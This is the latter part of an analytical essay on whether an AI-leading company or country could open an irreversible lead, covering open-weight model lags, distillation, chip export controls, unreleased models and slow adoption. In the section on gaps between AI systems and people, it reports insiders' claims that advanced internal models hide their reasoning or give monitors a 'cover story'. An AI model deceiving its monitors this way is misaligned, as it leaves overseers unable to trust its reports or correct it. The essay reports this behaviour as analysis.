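| Second | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 16 | 8 |
| Sixth | 64 | 32 |

The delay stays the same, but after three years of acceleration the lead is 64 times as large. At a hundred times the old pace, six months would bring as much progress as 50 years did before. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine an army facing another whose weapons come from 50 years later.

The table also applies when progress slows. If progress returns to its old pace, the follower is again only half a year behind six months later. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the leader can do something irreversible while its lead is large.

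Davidson questioned whether the delay would stay the same. Copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with a product or a published result, so he saw no reason why AI should speed up copying less than inventing. If copying also became 64 times as fast, the delay would shrink from six months to about three days, and the lead would still equal half a year of progress at the old pace.

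Kokotajlo was thinking of followers without comparable AI, while Davidson was thinking of countries that could buy American models or use slightly older Chinese ones. Kokotajlo agreed that diffusion might speed up almost a hundredfold if Germany, France and Brazil had equally good AI. Davidson agreed that a country with six-month-old AI might be too slow if progress was fast enough.

Davidson expects progress in AI software to run out at some point, which would let others catch up while factories and robots were still spreading. Kokotajlo expects the leader to be well into its industrial expansion by then, or to have sabotaged its rivals. Davidson answered that the leader would need companies like ASML, which keep some of their knowledge in employees' heads and on computers without an internet connection. Such companies could demand a large share of the gains or wait for the second-best AI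 developer.

Kokotajlo was also unconvinced by the argument that much of the new industry would be on foreign soil, because European colonisers built mines, railways and factories on other continents and the people living there did not get most of the benefit. Davidson agreed that the comparison was chilling but noted that governments can tax what happens in their territory. The colonial history is a reason not to simply assume that diffusion would close the gap, since machines can spread to a place without the people there owning them or learning the knowledge behind them.

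### How far behind are the followers now?

AI itself spreads most directly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

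A four-month lag may be larger than it sounds. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the index, less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the same week, and it scored 159. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months.

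Other tests give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which would explain the difference. The private figure is therefore probably the better measure of ability.

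Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier in hacking tests at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. The gap was wider on the hardest tasks. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained the most serious kind of control over the target in 20 cases on average, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

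Some reports describe a much smaller gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. These figures are differences in performance, so they are hard to compare with lags in time. On a test with a maximum score, the gap tends to shrink as all models approach 100 per cent. A model that scores 90 is only about 6 per cent below one that scores 96, but it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

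So the followers are between four and ten months behind, depending on the test, which is close to the delay in the worked example. If progress at the frontier has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, an eight-month lag now represents as much progress as a 16-month lag did before.

### Distillation, chips and unreleased models

One reason the lag has stayed short is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. As in an apprenticeship, some skill is lost in transmission because the pupil sees only what the expert shows. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does badly at hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so they provide few good examples.

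American companies are now trying to prevent distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that these efforts have helped delay the next large model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which had planned to release it in November 2026.

Limited access to advanced chips is another barrier. American export controls restrict their sale to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,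 with an exception for many American-owned customers. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, the sources told The Business Times. Suppose each release brings the company to within four months of the frontier, and it then falls a month further behind every month until the next one. With a release every six months, its average lag is seven months. With one release a year, its average lag is ten months, and the lag reaches 16 months just before each release.

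That calculation may be too pessimistic. Chinese developers have had to work with fewer chips for years and have become good at it. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. The rule had also been in force for only a week when the sources spoke, so it is too early to know how well it works. But a barrier of this kind could widen a gap, because it lengthens the delay in copying.

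Companies can also block diffusion by not releasing their best models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. All the lags above compare followers with models that outsiders can test. If the leaders' internal models are six months ahead of their public ones, a follower that trails the public models by eight months is 14 months behind the internal ones.

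Rivals can't learn from the answers of an unreleased model, but its owner can still use it for research. Keeping models internal for safety could therefore widen the gap even if nobody intends it to. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### OpenAI and Anthropic find the same proofs

Secrecy prevents copying but not independent discovery. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve the logic puzzle 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Anthropic then posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that one of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog how both companies released proofs on 23 November of VP ≠ VNP,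 a statement about the difficulty of algebraic calculations open since the late 1970s.

Anthropic dates its 3-SAT algorithm to ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so its model did not need the announcement to find the answer. The two release dates in November are less informative, because a company with a finished proof has every reason to publish as soon as its rival does. Rumours can help too, because knowing that a rival has solved a problem shows that it is worth a large search.

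Like Darwin and Wallace, the two companies also drew on much the same knowledge. Their models learned from the same mathematical literature, and language models tend to have similar ideas. Matching discoveries also attract more attention than those only one company made, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased model. Still, two such matches in a month would be surprising if one company were years ahead. In mathematics, the gap between these two leaders is probably weeks or months.

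This is evidence against a lasting monopoly by one company. We can infer little from it about gaps between countries, because both companies are American and have access to the best chips. If neither company pulls far ahead, they will compete for customers, and Davidson expects such competition to help spread technology abroad.

### Having AI and making use of it

Suppose everyone could use the same models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what the models can do. A hospital, for example, has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes before a better model helps its patients, and a new version does not shorten those steps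 much.

If they are right, a lag of a few months in models matters less than a difference of years in adoption. Suppose one country's models are eight months behind the leader's, but its firms take four years to reorganise around them, while the leader's firms take six. Its firms will finish 16 months before the leader's, putting it ahead in practical use. China may be aiming for a lead of this kind. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across manufacturing, health care, science and government, and that AGI is not their goal. He also said that China's best models were several months or more behind.

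Slow adoption could widen the gap for poorer countries. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries over about two centuries. They found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to, but that the difference in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has grown. By one estimate, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is a twenty-fifth today, although Malians were not barred from learning about technologies such as the steam engine. Low wages are part of the reason adoption is slow. A robot that costs $30,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $40,000, but not one who earns $3,000.

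Slow institutions would also hold back the leader, which gives followers time to catch up. These institutions would matter less in AI research, where a company can use a better model the day it finishes training it.

### Between AI systems and people

In all these cases there are people on both sides of the gap, but Kokotajlo thinks another gap could open between AI systems and people. He expects people would not be clever enough to understand many of the technologies that superhuman AIs designed. People would understand others but find them too difficult to manufacture. They could eventually copy the rest, but only after the AIs had replaced those technologies with better ones.

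The volume of AI output is already a problem. It would take about 120 million people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, to read the 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI could produce daily in 2025. Summaries help only if the models write them honestly. Mills reports that, according to insiders, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models really smarter than people would be able to trick them.

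Henrich's model suggests that adding human learners would not help much. With 10,000 learners, people can keep up a skill if the typical learner falls short of the expert by less than 9.8 times b, which measures how much the learners' results vary. Keeping up a skill with twice that shortfall would take about 180 million learners. An AI instance, by contrast, can copy the same skill without loss.

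But people can benefit from a discovery without understanding it. Parents can use Jones's rehydration recipe without knowing how the gut absorbs water, and Levy hoped that people would learn from the inventions of superhuman AIs. Davidson's German factory workers would get better robots even if they didn't understand the design.

So far, experts have also been able to follow the most impressive results. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the first. People and AI tools extended the Navier–Stokes result within three months. Lean can check proofs that nobody has time to read.

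Other fields, though, have no equally reliable check. Sharing the results also closes only part of the gap, because people who use machines that only AIs can design still can't make them. They would depend on the AIs, or on whoever controls the AIs, to keep supplying the machines and to be truthful about what the machines do.

### Twelve years instead of 11,500

The technological differences that Europeans found in 1500 had taken about 11,500 years to develop. Kremer's model uses population density as its measure of technology, and by recent estimates the Old World was then about 15 times as densely populated as mainland Australia. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 3 per cent a year while the other grew by 30 per cent, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, the second would be 15 times as large as the first in less than 12 years. The comparison is rough because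 output and population density are different things, but it shows how much faster a gap might develop.

An export control or a trade secret would also have to hold for only about a decade, whereas the sea isolated Tasmania for hundreds of generations. American controls on AI chips have already lasted four years.

But contact is much better now than it was for the palawa, who got no mainland inventions at all. Four months, the shortest estimated lag, is to 12 years as about 320 years is to 11,500. On that scale, the developers of open-weight models are like an island people who get every mainland invention about three centuries late.
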